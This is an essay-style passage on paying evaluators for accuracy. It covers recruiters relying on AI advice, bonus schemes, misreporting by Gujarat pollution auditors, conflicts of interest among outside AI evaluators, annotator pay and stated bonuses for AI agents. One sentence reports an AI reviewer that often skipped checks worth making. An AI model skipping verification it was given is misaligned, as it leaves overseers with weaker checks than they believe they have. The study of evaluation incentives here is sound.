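Evaluators paid for accuracy should check an AI system less as it improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their CVs. The applicants' profiles came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.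 Some worked alone. Others received advice from an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed the advice more often, which fits the theory. The effect on their accuracy is much less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The weaker AI's advantage was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and only narrowly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

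The instructions also described the stronger AI more favourably, so the recruiters may have reacted to the description as well as to the accuracy figure. In the group with the 85% AI, the AI alone would have beaten the recruiters by more than 10 percentage points. Their own judgement made the results worse, so paying for more effort isn't always worthwhile. Because every recruiter had the same bonus, we can't tell from the experiment whether a larger one would have kept them alert.

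In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) did vary the pay. Their model compares following an AI's advice with solving a problem oneself. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and solving the problem takes effort worth 1 penny, a person should follow the AI even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are. A bonus for solving the problem correctly removes this bias if it equals the cost of effort divided by the person's chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, the bonus is 1.25 pence.

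The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to work it out themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for working out the answer only when the AI was unsure.

| Pay scheme | Followed the AI | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Correct answers | Pictures finished |
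|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed what people did. In the third group, they followed the AI on 10% of the pictures that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't. But many who chose to solve a picture themselves then gave the AI's answer. Some must have agreed with it, but others wrote that they had chosen this option to collect the bonus. The scheme paid for an easily observed choice, which people could make without thinking any harder.

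The differences in accuracy are too small to rely on. Holstein and colleagues report t-statistics of about 5 and 6, but differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation, with 60 people in each group, should give only about 0.5. The fall in reliance on the AI is well over a standard deviation, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in the third group and 16.3 in the group without a bonus. An employer who needs many pictures classified could therefore lose from this bonus even if it improves accuracy.

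### Auditors and the firms that pay them

Evaluators may also have a reason to misreport what they found. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution, and they normally choose and pay that auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fee of 45,000 rupees (about $960) from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than it cost to take and analyse all the required samples.

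In the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms also reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, although this estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

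In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, which they measured with the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Because the fee depended on rank, the average stayed at 45,000 however noisy the repeat readings were. An employer who doesn't know how noisy her measurements are could also fix her budget by paying by rank, though the noise would still affect how strongly the fee rewarded care.

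When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, which suggests that auditors became more honest. This evidence is weaker than the main result because accuracy pay started for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so the estimate assumes that their readings would otherwise have followed that trend. The experiment also can't separate the effects of random assignment, the higher fee and the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee alone would have had much effect, since auditors could have taken the money and reported as before.

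More measurement without new incentives had a smaller effect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports a preliminary analysis of a related experiment in which government inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that penalties were too many steps removed from an inspection to change what factories did.

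### Who pays outside evaluators of AI

Some outside evaluators of frontier AI models avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by not charging developers. METR, a US nonprofit, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. UK AISI is a government body, and Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself.

The Gujarat system changed where auditors' pay came from, but it also took away factories' power to choose their auditor. An AI developer that decides who may test an unreleased model still has that power, even if it pays evaluators nothing. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be for a regulator or a common fund to assign evaluators, pay them and have a second team repeat some of the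 tests.

It is hard to say how much this would improve AI evaluations. The Gujarat auditors measured standard pollutants against legal limits, and the engineers could repeat a reading with the same equipment. Evaluators of AI often have to decide what to measure, and two honest teams may choose different tests. Nobody has measured a rate of false reports in AI evaluation to compare with Gujarat's 29%. The factories that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest, which the regulator was most likely to punish. More honest reports about AI models might change developers' behaviour less if a bad result has no consequences.

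### Whether noisier jobs have weaker incentives

The formula for the best slope, β = 1/(1 + rkσ²), predicts that employers will use weaker incentives where noise is greater. Canice Prendergast's 2002 article *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* found little support for this in existing studies, which covered jobs such as running companies, farming rented land and operating franchises. If anything, the evidence suggested that incentives were stronger in more uncertain settings. Prendergast argues that employers in such settings don't know what workers should do, so they leave the decisions to the workers and pay for results.

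This is evidence against using the formula to predict which contracts employers choose, but weaker evidence against using it to set pay, because the employers may have been solving a different problem. Prendergast's argument is also about uncertainty in the work itself, whereas a reviewer of AI drafts usually has clear instructions and the noise comes from the auditor who scores her. Her employer therefore has no similar reason to respond to noise with stronger incentives.

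Weak incentives appear to be common in data annotation. *Incentive Structures*, a guide by Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers, recommends hourly pay, at least at first, and reports that many of the leading AI labs Mercor works with have adopted it. Mercor warns that annotators paid per task rush and pick easy tasks, and that paying for quality requires an objective rating and will probably lead to disputes. Mercor earns a percentage of what annotators are paid, so it has a financial interest in how they are paid, but its reasons are plausible.

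In Mercor's account, employers avoid strong incentives because they can measure quantity much better than quality and would get more of what they measure, whereas the reason in the formula is that workers dislike risk. Hourly pay is consistent with both explanations, so its popularity doesn't show that employers are responding to risk. A better test would compare similar annotation projects whose audits differ in reliability, to see whether bonuses are weaker where audits are less reliable.

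### Telling an AI system about its pay

An employer can also promise an AI agent a bonus in its instructions. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested the effect of such a promise on two language models using 60 office tasks, such as scheduling and working with tables. Half of the 240 runs included a message saying that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The smaller model's success rate was 90% without the message and 87% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Su sent the more valuable tasks to the larger model and allowed a retry after a failure, the agents completed every task with or without the message.

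This is weak evidence that stated incentives don't work. The smaller model already did nearly everything right except scheduling, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement. Its success rate on those was 60% without the message and 53% with it, a difference of one task. A sample this small could easily miss a true change of 30 percentage points. The promised bonus also had no real consequence for the model. Giving the agent better resources raised success on the scheduling tasks to 100%, at almost five times the overall cost. However, that changed what the agent could do rather than its incentives.

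The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* had a more specific incentive, stated in minutes, but it often skipped checks that were worth making. An employer therefore can't assume that an AI agent will choose the option with the highest stated payoff.

If a promised bonus failed to change a model's behavior, that would be little evidence of how reward in training affects it, because training doesn't depend on the model reading an offer and deciding to accept it. It would also be little evidence of how an AI provider responds to pay, since a provider receives real money and can respond by changing the model it runs.

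To test stated incentives properly, researchers would need to use tasks that the model completes about half the time and vary the size of the stated reward and the cost of effort separately. They could measure effort by the number of lookups the model makes or the amount of computing it uses. They should also include a message of the same length that mentions no reward, because extra text alone can change a model's behaviour.

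### A direct test of the designs

None of these experiments compares worst-case pay with pay designed for a known distribution. Unusual noise might take a long time to appear in a field trial, but researchers can create it in a laboratory.

Researchers could start with the proofreading task, where pay does affect effort and they know how many typos each worker finds. Suppose a careful worker finds 16 of the 20 typos and a careless one finds 10. Half the workers would earn a bonus for scoring at least 15, and the other half would earn a fixed rate per point. Both contracts would offer the same extra pay for careful work when noise is low. The researchers would raise or lower some workers' scores at random by 1 point, and others' by 8 points.

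With 1 point of noise, the careful worker always earns the bonus and the careless one never does. With 8 points, both earn it half the time, so the bonus gives them no reason to be careful. The fixed rate rewards care equally at both noise levels, because the average score is the same. Worst-case theory predicts that the larger noise will reduce effort under the bonus but not under the fixed rate. If the number of typos found has a standard deviation of 5, it would take about 460 workers in each of the four groups to detect a 1.3-typo difference between the change under the bonus and the change under the fixed rate.

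The researchers should repeat the test with workers who have seen many past scores and others who have seen none, since the worst-case theorems mostly assume an agent who knows the noise. If only the informed workers slack off when the noise increases, worst-case pay is more worth its cost for an experienced AI provider than for a newly hired annotator. If neither group slacks off, the employer can safely use the cheaper bonus for this kind of work. If effort also drops under the fixed rate, workers are reacting to risk or to frustration with an erratic score, and a contract that protects only their average pay won't keep them careful.
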